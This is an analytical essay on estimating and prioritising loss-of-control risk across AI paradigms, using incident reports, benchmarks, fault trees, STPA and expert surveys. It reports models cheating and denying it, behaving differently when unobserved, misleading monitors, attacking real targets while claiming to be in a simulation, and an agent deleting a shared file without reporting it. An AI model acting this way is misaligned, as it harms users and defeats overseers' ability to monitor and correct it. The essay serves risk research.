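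OpenAI did not initially disclose the wiki incident, and commented only after outside researchers had documented it. It said that the case resembled ones it had already shared and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents' activity had reached more websites than previously known. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* has since set out what the company will disclose. But the framework is voluntary, so an increase in published cases after September may reflect the new policy as much as any change in the models.

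Reports from users have different biases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. The 3.4% is a share of complaints, and the share of all failures that are severe may be very different.

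Failures of software that doesn't use machine learning are probably much less likely to enter these collections, because people tend to describe them as glitches or human error. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, does include the flash crash. It also partly sorts incidents by technique, using a scheme that Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor introduced in 2022. Annotators record what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault caused the harm. They mark each entry as known or only potential, since news reports often leave out how a system worked.

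These labels help researchers find examples of how a technique has failed. They cannot supply a failure rate, because annotators have labeled only part of the database and nobody records how many similar systems ran without trouble. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news articles, so its totals depend partly on how much journalists report on AI. It also uses AI to write explanations of why an event counts as an incident, as in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026).

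*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what records developers should keep for investigators. To be useful for comparing paradigms, a report would need to include at least the technique, the agent's permissions, the length of its task and the number of similar runs that ended without harm.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows how many runs there were and can give every system the same task. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only until its release, as Cohen and colleagues warned.

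When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the package it had published, the model admitted more readily that its actions might have caused harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This hints that being watched affects behaviour.

Simulations can also overstate how often a model would do real harm. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, in which case the 30% would be too high. But that is not safe to assume, because during the real incident Mythos 5 also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence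 was unambiguous.

Asking a model about its behaviour does not solve the problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

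A symbolic system will usually behave the same way in a test as in use, because it cannot distinguish the two unless someone programs it to. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, as the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed in 2015. Its software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An inspector with access to the code could in principle have found that rule, but a neural network that has learned to recognise tests has no comparable line of code to find.

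### Twenty models from one paradigm

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares 20 models on how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. This cheating is called reward hacking, because the model satisfies whatever measures its success without doing what the user wanted. Each score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

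*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asks an agent to free up storage space that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
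| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, even though all these models belong to the same broad paradigm, neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning. A forecaster who knew only a model's paradigm could not predict whether it would cheat almost never or most of the time. Knowing the developer would not be enough either, since the rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

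Training probably explains much of the difference in how often models try to cheat. In AISI's test, the five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI thought the rate depended heavily on how a model was trained, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability. Anthropic similarly found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5.

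An agent's behaviour can depend as much on its setting as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents in which agents could see their teammates' work. When there was no work to see yet, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model that scores well when tested alone may therefore behave much worse in a team, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in a team.

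Cheating is also an imperfect proxy for loss of control. A model that deletes a colleague's file may be neither able nor inclined to escape human oversight, and one that almost never cheats at small tasks might still cheat when the stakes are high. The measurements can also be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that testers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and both can miss it. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a computer can automatically detect when a model takes one. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested. Such errors could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%, but probably not most of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

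Such a wide spread is a good reason to treat a paradigm's P(L | C) as an average over very different systems and to give it a wide range. The average could mislead if the first dangerously capable system is unusually safe or unsafe for its paradigm. It could also be too low if several developers build such systems at about the same time, because one badly trained system may be enough for people to lose control. Suppose four developers each release a dangerous system, three with a 1% chance of escaping control and one with a 20% chance. The average is 5.75%, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 22% (1 − 0.99³ × 0.80).

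Gray Swan's published comparison covers models from only one paradigm, so the spread among them does not show that paradigms are useless as predictors. Showing that would require comparing the variation within paradigms with the variation between them. If symbolic agents could do the same tasks, they might all cheat less than Astra, or they might vary just as widely, depending on how well their programmers had written the goals.

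## Calculating expected loss for each paradigm

The expected loss for each paradigm is the product of P(C), P(L | C) and severity. The table calculates it for three paradigms, using invented inputs. "Learned agents" are neural networks that developers train by reinforcement learning and release as agents. Severity is 100 in every row, so only the two probabilities affect the ranking.

| Paradigm | Chance of being first to produce dangerous systems | Chance of losing control of them | Severity | Expected loss |
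|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agents | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Brain-like AGI | 0.15 | 0.20 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Symbolic planners | 0.02 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.1 |

In this example, people are twice as likely to lose control of brain-like AGI as of learned agents. But brain-like AGI is a quarter as likely to arrive first, so its expected loss is half as large.

The 15% for brain-like AGI is far above the 2% in the earlier estimate for the end of 2031. The higher figure would suit someone who uses a later deadline or finds Byrnes's argument convincing. The first column adds up to 77%, and the remaining 23% covers other paradigms and the chance that nobody builds such systems.

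Expected loss is easy to calculate. The usefulness of the resulting ranking of paradigms depends on where the inputs come from and how wrong they would have to be to change it.

### Fault trees

An analyst can estimate the probability of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Branches meet at an AND gate if all the failures below it must happen together, and at an OR gate if any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, she multiplies the probabilities that each failure does *not* happen and subtracts the result from 1.

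Suppose people lose control of an agent if it tries to evade oversight (20%), its monitor misses the attempt (10%) and the emergency shutdown fails (10%). The AND gate gives 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that people hand the agent so much authority that they cannot take it back. The OR gate then gives 1 − (0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.2%. Most of this P(L | C) comes from passive loss of control, which an estimate based only on escape would leave out.

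The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If the shutdown relies on the monitor's alarm, it might fail half the time when the monitor misses an attempt. The probability of escape would then be 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1%, five times the first figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a realistic worry for learned agents because, as Anthropic found, a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

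The best-known fault tree for AI is by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, two risk analysts. They published it in 2017 in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. It covers AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people. In outline, a catastrophe requires two things:

- **The system gains a decisive advantage.** Someone builds an AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, and attempts to contain it fail.
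- **It then acts harmfully.** People have failed to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum took this structure from published arguments and added interventions that might block some of the branches. They did not fill in the probabilities.

To compare paradigms, an estimator can copy the tree for each one and look for branches that differ. The branch for failing to give the system safe goals probably differs, because programmers write a symbolic planner's goal but have no safe reward function for brain-like AGI. If a failure at an AND gate is equally likely under every paradigm, it multiplies all the totals by the same factor, so the estimator can leave it out without changing the ranking and has fewer probabilities to guess.

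The tree has no branch for passive loss of control or for harm from many weaker systems acting together. Anyone using it to cover loss of control in general would have to add both through an OR gate.

Some of the missing probabilities could come from research on safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. Subtracting that probability from one gives the strategy's probability of failure, which is needed for a fault tree.

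### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, uses such trees as part of a larger procedure. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what could follow, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each sequence. For a pump or a valve, they can use records of how often similar parts have failed, but there are no comparable records for an AI system that undermines oversight.

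*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the method to AI systems. The assessor starts with aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. For each aspect, the assessor looks for ways it could cause harm, then traces the steps between the system and the harm, working forward from one and backward from the other. The assessor gives each path a likelihood band and a severity band, which a software tool combines into a report card. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, so that if a second assessor reaches a different result, the two can find the assumption they disagree on.

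In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces paths in a similar way but without probabilities. Each path runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In one example, the hazard is a model that can help people make biological weapons, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Such a path is easier to defend than a probability and can serve as the first draft of a fault tree, but it does not show whether one catastrophe is more likely than another.

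Wisakanto and colleagues' framework assesses particular AI systems, so applying it to a paradigm requires choosing systems to represent that paradigm. Several leading models could represent learned agents, although the choice would probably matter a great deal, judging by Gray Swan's cheating rates. There is no powerful symbolic planner to assess, and no brain-like AGI of any kind.

Expected loss estimates built from fault trees are biased against the systems an assessor can examine, because she will find the most paths to harm in those systems and each path adds to the total through an OR gate. A paradigm that nobody has studied will look safe because its list of paths is short. One remedy is to check every paradigm against the same list of hazards and add an allowance for undiscovered paths, with a larger allowance for paradigms that have been studied less.

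### Unsafe interactions

Some safety engineers think multiplying the probabilities of failures misses the most important accidents. Their alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system leaves its safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that older methods work well when a system's behaviour is mostly fixed and an analyst can trace an accident to a broken part. AI systems learn and adapt, so they often meet neither condition.

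The method for applying STAMP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that could be unsafe, because someone gives them when they are harmful, fails to give them when they are needed, or gives them at the wrong time or for the wrong duration.
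4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show what STPA adds. The loss was damage to outside companies, and the hazard was a model with hacking tools that could reach the internet. Staff could have stopped the runs, but they believed the model had no internet access. Nobody looked at the feedback that would have corrected this belief until after the runs were over. A search for broken parts would find the configuration mistake, but STPA also draws attention to the missing feedback, which would have let other mistakes go unnoticed too.

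The paper by Steve Barrett (not the Barrett who worked on the fault tree) and his co-authors sorts causes by their place in the control loop. A controller may have bad decision rules or an inaccurate model of the process it controls. The process itself may change, and sensors and actuators may fail or respond too late. The team demonstrates the framework on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

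STPA lists dangerous scenarios and the constraints that would prevent them. It does not produce probabilities, so it cannot rank paradigms by expected loss. This version also covers only a simple control loop, not groups of agents or systems that modify themselves, and the team considers it an open question whether the framework would work for AGI.

Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a straight path from cause to harm, and methods such as STPA where feedback loops and interactions matter more. The 2010 flash crash, with its feedback between trading volume and selling, is an example of the second kind of risk. Analysts can also combine the two approaches by using STPA to find routes to loss of control that a fault tree lacks, then adding those routes to the tree to weigh them. If nobody can estimate the probability of a route, the range for P(L | C) should be wider.

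### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Where there are no failure records, analysts often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, with reasons but without names, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

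The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at about 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

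They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks.

| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
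| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Every risk stayed above 5%.

The Delphi study ranks risks without asking experts to compare the dangers of different paradigms, such as neural networks and symbolic planners. Turning their answers into a ranking of paradigms would require deciding how much of each risk to attribute to each paradigm, and the study has no data on that. Because the forecasts end in 2030, most of the experts were presumably thinking of systems like today's. At best, the results provide some evidence about learned agents.

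Even for learned agents, the 17% for AI pursuing its own goals cannot simply replace the 6% (0.60 × 0.10) in the example, because the study's threshold for catastrophe is low. The Playbook's severity scale classes AI-imposed blackouts costing $2.3 trillion as a bounded loss of control, even though that is 23 times the study's financial threshold. Multiplying 17% by a severity of 100 would treat every catastrophe the study counts as if it were among the worst possible. The 24 risks also cannot be added up, because one catastrophe could involve several of them.

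The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but using stricter definitions of catastrophe. One tournament counted only events that kill at least 800 million people.

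### A survey that separated three routes

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022, published in *Futures* in 2023), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey rated technical paradigms separately, though only in broad groups. They surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums about 47 possible developments, grouped into 14 topics such as the speed of progress and the strength of regulation. They received 79 responses about how likely these developments were and 42 about their impact on society and security, with higher impact scores being worse.

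Respondents gave the highest impact scores to a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities (88 out of 100), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). The developments they thought most likely were that advanced AI would come from the United States or Europe (78) and that giving it the right goals would remain the main technical problem (74).

One of the 14 topics was the paradigm that would lead to advanced AI.

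| Route to advanced AI | Likelihood | Impact | Product, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning, scaled up | 50 | 76 | 38 |
| Current machine learning plus something else | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| An entirely new paradigm | 60 | 34 | 20 |

The last column multiplies the two scores, following the expected-loss formula, and is not from the study. The current paradigm has the highest product. This is the closest thing to a published ranking of paradigms by expected harm, but it is weak evidence. The survey had no separate entry for symbolic AI or brain-like AGI. "Something else" could mean common-sense reasoning or genetic algorithms, and a new paradigm could be almost anything. The answers also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

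The scores do not measure the quantities in the formula either. The three likelihoods add up to 182% because respondents rated each route separately, and the impact scores cover far more than loss of control. Respondents may have rated the current paradigm as worse because it would bring advanced AI sooner. Kilian conceded in *AI Alternative Futures*, his call for participants, that the impact questions were "especially vague and hard to judge". *Instructions*, which appears to be the survey form or a version of it, defines "very likely" as 80–95% in one place and 91–100% in another.

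Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores for pairs of developments instead of multiplying them, and grouped 1,120 pairs into four scenarios. In the scenario with the greatest impact, the current paradigm makes a sudden leap during an arms race. The averages are not probabilities. For example, AGI scored 51% for likelihood and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair scored 53%. But the chance of both happening cannot exceed 51%, and it would be 28% if they were independent. This matters less for the study's purpose, which was to explore possible futures rather than forecast them.

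### When the ranking reverses

Neither survey has inputs for the three paradigms in the example, so an estimator has to use her own judgement and then test how much the results depend on it. Suppose progress in language models slows, and she moves 15 percentage points of P(C) from learned agents to brain-like AGI.

- **Learned agents:** 0.45 × 0.10 × 100 = 4.5
- **Brain-like AGI:** 0.30 × 0.20 × 100 = 6.0

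The order has reversed, although she has not changed her mind about how hard either paradigm is to control. A shift of only 10 points, to 0.50 and 0.25, is enough to tie the two at 5.0. Few forecasters could confidently say that the right figure for learned agents is 60% rather than 50%.

A sensitivity check changes one input at a time. Halving either probability for learned agents ties them with brain-like AGI, and so does doubling either probability for brain-like AGI. Symbolic planners rank last more securely. Even if people were certain to lose control of them, their expected loss would be 0.02 × 1 × 100 = 2.0, still below the 3.0 for brain-like AGI. More research on how symbolic planners fail therefore could not change their rank, but a higher P(C) for them or lower figures for the other paradigms could.

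The check changes one input at a time, but several could be wrong together. Replacing each input with a range shows the effect of several errors at once, although these ranges are also invented.

| Paradigm | Chance of being first | Chance of losing control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agents | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 1.2 to 18.8 |
| Brain-like AGI | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.1 to 15.0 |
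| Symbolic planners | 0.005 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.005 to 0.8 |

Only one comparison holds across the ranges, which is that learned agents are worse than symbolic planners. Brain-like AGI overlaps with both.

The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because both inputs for a paradigm are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. The three highest probabilities of being first also add up to 109%, so they cannot all be right. A simulation can deal with both problems by drawing thousands of sets of inputs, rejecting the impossible ones and counting how often each paradigm ranks first. A result such as "learned agents rank first in 70% of the draws" is more informative than a comparison of 6.0 with 3.0.

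Wide ranges also affect the central estimate. Suppose someone thinks the chance of losing control of brain-like AGI is equally likely to be 1%, 20% or 75%. The middle value is 20%, but the expected-loss formula uses the mean, which is 32%. Using the mean raises the expected loss from 3.0 to 4.8. An estimator who uses the middle value will usually understate the risk from the paradigms she knows least about.

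### Factors that move together

P(L | C) assumes that dangerous systems already exist, which is easy to forget when estimating it. Suppose that progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that fast progress makes learned agents both more likely to become dangerous and harder to control.

| | Chance of being first | Chance of losing control | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
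| Fast progress | 0.90 | 0.16 | 14.4% |
| Slow progress | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.2% |
| Simple average | 0.60 | 0.10 | 7.8% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 6%, as in the original example, but the average of the two products is 7.8%. The correct P(L | C) is 13% (7.8 / 60), because three-quarters of the cases in which dangerous learned agents arrive first involve fast progress. Someone who pictures a typical future, rather than one in which dangerous systems have arrived, will therefore underestimate P(L | C).

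Only one paradigm can be first, so raising P(C) for brain-like AGI means lowering it for something else. The chances of loss probably rise and fall together across paradigms, since weak regulation or careless deployment would make any powerful system harder to control. If either multiplies P(L | C) by the same factor in every row, the total changes but the ranking does not. In that case, uncertainty about regulation may matter less for choosing between paradigms than for deciding how much to spend on safety overall.

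### Risk matrices and long chains

Many organisations avoid exact numbers by using the bands of a risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. In the original example, the chance of loss of control is 3% for brain-like AGI and 0.1% for symbolic planners. If the lowest band covers any probability under 5%, both get the same rating, although the first is 30 times as likely.

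The matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one when a probability or severity falls near the edge of a band. Suppose "high" likelihood starts at 20% and "high" severity at 30. A risk with a 21% probability and a severity of 31 is high on both and has an expected loss of about 6.5. A risk with a 19% probability and a severity of 100 has only medium likelihood, so the matrix ranks it lower, but its expected loss is 19.

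The Delphi results show this loss of detail. Dangerous capabilities and competition both have a mean of 3.49 on the study's five-point severity scale, but the experts gave them a 21.5% and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, respectively. The scale treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the others, even though "severe" covers losses of at most $10 billion and "catastrophic" covers losses of at least $100 billion, including extinction.

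MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots each of the 24 risks as a point instead of placing it in a cell, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. Multiplying the two values would count probability twice, because expected severity is already a probability-weighted average.

Splitting a probability into many steps causes a different problem, because small errors in each step can compound into a large error in the result. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied six conditional probabilities: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%, and subtracting 10 lowers it to 2%. Errors of that size would be hard to notice in any single step. Carlsmith later raised his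 estimate to more than 10%.

Long chains often give estimates that are too low. People tend to choose moderate probabilities for every step, and six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. They may also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, which should often raise its probability. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Using too few steps can make the estimate too high, because people may find a vivid story likely when they haven't counted everything it requires.

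Splitting a factor therefore makes sense only when there is separate evidence about its parts. For learned agents, it is useful to split P(L | C) into the probability that an agent tries to evade oversight and the probability that a monitor catches it, because researchers can test both. The same split would not help for brain-like AGI, because both probabilities would be guesses.

### False precision

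Critics can reasonably say that these numbers are falsely precise. Writing 6.0 and 3.0 suggests that they were measured, when the inputs are opinions about systems that do not exist. Experts also disagree so widely about loss of control that an average of their views doesn't describe anyone's opinion very well. And people tend to repeat numbers without the caveats.

The wording of a survey question can also influence the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large survey with three differently worded questions about human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought that many of the questions took the existential threat for granted, and some told respondents to assume that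 machines able to outperform people would exist. An answer given under that assumption is closer to P(L | C) than to the overall risk, so treating it as the overall risk leaves out P(C).

The usual reply is that people who allocate research effort already rely on numbers, whether or not they write them down. Suppose a funder accepts an expected loss of 6.0 for learned agents and thinks there is a 40% chance people would lose control of brain-like AGI. If she treats learned agents as the greater danger, she must believe that brain-like AGI has less than a 15% chance of arriving first, since 0.15 × 0.40 × 100 = 6.0. She may never have considered that figure, but once she writes it down, she can ask whether she believes it and a colleague can dispute it.

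This reply is right but limited. A decision implies that one quantity is larger than another, but not a precise value for either. Even the ordering may not follow, because a funder can have good reasons to support work on the smaller danger, such as a better chance of progress. So the reply justifies using rough numbers to check a decision, but not ranking two paradigms by a difference that a small change in the inputs would erase.

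Nuclear engineering went through a similar dispute. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so its analysis of what could go wrong proved more useful than its estimate of how likely a meltdown was. Estimating AI risk is harder, because researchers lack the kind of data that reactor engineers had on how often valves stick.

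A careful estimator would report the results of the invented example without decimals. Learned agents are probably a greater danger than symbolic planners, and no reasonable change to the inputs alters that. Learned agents and brain-like AGI are too close to rank, because their order depends mainly on whether the chance that brain-like AGI arrives first is above or below about 25%.

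## Turning expected loss into research priorities

A funder needs to compare the marginal value of safety work on each paradigm, meaning the expected loss that one more unit of effort would remove. This value is not always highest for the paradigm with the largest expected loss, because many people may already be working to make that paradigm safe.

### From expected loss to marginal value

The standard way to estimate marginal value comes from charitable giving. The EA Forum traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 to choose causes for donors, and to a quantitative version that the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt produced in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, uses three ratios:

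- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in effort
- neglectedness = proportional increase in effort / extra person

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, because the other units cancel. Solving the whole problem would remove a paradigm's entire expected loss, so importance equals that loss. If R people already work on the problem, adding one more increases the total by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R.

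Tractability depends on how progress responds to effort. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from 10 people to 20 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In symbols, R people solve a share of k ln R plus a constant, and the slope of that curve is k/R. One more person therefore solves about k/R of the problem:

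**Marginal value = expected loss × k / R**

If doubling the effort solves 10% of the problem, k is about 0.14 (0.10 / ln 2). When k is the same for every paradigm, we can compare their marginal values by dividing expected loss by existing effort. The headcounts below are invented, and the losses come from the earlier example.

| Paradigm | Expected loss | People working on its safety | Loss per person |
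|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agents | 6.0 | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Brain-like AGI | 3.0 | 20 | 0.15 |

In this example, the next researcher is worth 25 times as much on brain-like AGI, because it has half the expected loss but only one-fiftieth as many researchers. The headcounts differ far more than the losses, so counting the researchers correctly matters more than refining the estimates of loss.

Not everyone should change fields, because the advantage of moving shrinks as more people move. With 680 people on learned agents and 340 on brain-like AGI, the value of adding one more person is about 0.0088 in either field, so nobody else should move. If returns are logarithmic, effort is best divided in proportion to expected loss.

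### How far logarithmic returns hold

Cotton-Barratt gives several reasons to expect logarithmic returns in a field with many separate problems. Researchers tend to solve the easy ones first, and the difficulty of the rest varies enormously. If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make linear progress. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, which fits this pattern. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached the same conclusion about major scientific discoveries.

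Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, points out that if one problem is a tenth as tractable as another, matching the progress from one doubling of effort on the other takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many people. By the same reasoning, low tractability alone could cancel brain-like AGI's 25-to-1 advantage only if it took 25 doublings, a 33-million-fold increase, to match one doubling on learned agents. That is hard to believe of most problems, though Kwa makes an exception for those that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation.

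The formula is least reliable for fields with very few people, where it gives the most striking answers. If ten people worked on the safety of symbolic planners, the loss per person would be 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, more than for learned agents, even though symbolic planners have a sixtieth of the expected loss. With one person it would be 0.1. A commenter on Kwa's essay points out that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no noticeable difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people.

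Cotton-Barratt also accepts that his law fails at the start of a field, but he expects early returns to be higher than it implies. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors in young fields, and only logarithmically in mature ones. For brain-like AGI, early returns would be higher than the law implies if twenty people can do useful work on their own, and lower if they would first need tools, laboratories and a larger community.

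*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* objects that we have less reason to expect diminishing returns in charitable work than in markets, and that returns may even increase. *Against neglectedness* proposes using a project's history to estimate how quickly its returns diminish, instead of assuming a curve. That method would be better where a history exists, but safety research on a paradigm that hasn't been built has almost none.

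The headcount can be wrong. In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) warns against using a broad definition of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow one to count the people working on it. The 20 people in the example might include only those who describe their work as safety research on brain-like AGI. Neuroscientists who study how the brain produces sympathy could also be contributing unintentionally. If their work equaled that of another 180 people, the loss per person would fall from 0.15 to 0.015.

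Vaintrob also shows that adding large, neglected but hopeless problems to a cause can inflate its estimated value. Importance might rise a thousandfold, while an estimator who assumes that tractability varies little might lower tractability by only a factor of 100. The cause then looks ten times better, although the money would pay for the same work as before. "Make every possible future paradigm safe" would be such a cause.

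### Work that carries over

Safety research on one paradigm may also reduce the risk from another (a spillover). Suppose 1,000 people work on learned agents and 20 on brain-like AGI. If 30% of the work on learned agents carries over to brain-like AGI and nothing carries over in the other direction, the effective effort on brain-like AGI is 20 + (0.30 × 1,000) = 320 people.

- **One more person on brain-like AGI:** 3.0 / 320 = 0.0094
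- **One more person on learned agents:** (6.0 / 1,000) + (0.30 × 3.0 / 320) = 0.0088

The 25-to-1 advantage has almost disappeared. Most of the change comes from the first calculation, because the thousand people on learned agents have already found many of the easy results that apply to both paradigms. The two values are equal when 32% carries over. At 30%, the best division of effort is about 971 people on learned agents and 49 on the other paradigm, so 29 researchers should move instead of 320.

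Direct work on brain-like AGI is also limited because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist. If this makes direct work a tenth as effective, the 20 researchers count as 2 and the effective effort is 302.

| Assumptions | Learned agents | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over | 0.0060 | 0.1500 |
| 30% carries over | 0.0088 | 0.0094 |
| 30% carries over, and direct work is a tenth as effective | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |

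The order has reversed, and learned agents now lead by about 9 to 1. The handicap alone could not have reversed it, because without spillover, cutting the value of direct work from 0.15 to 0.015 would still leave it above 0.006.

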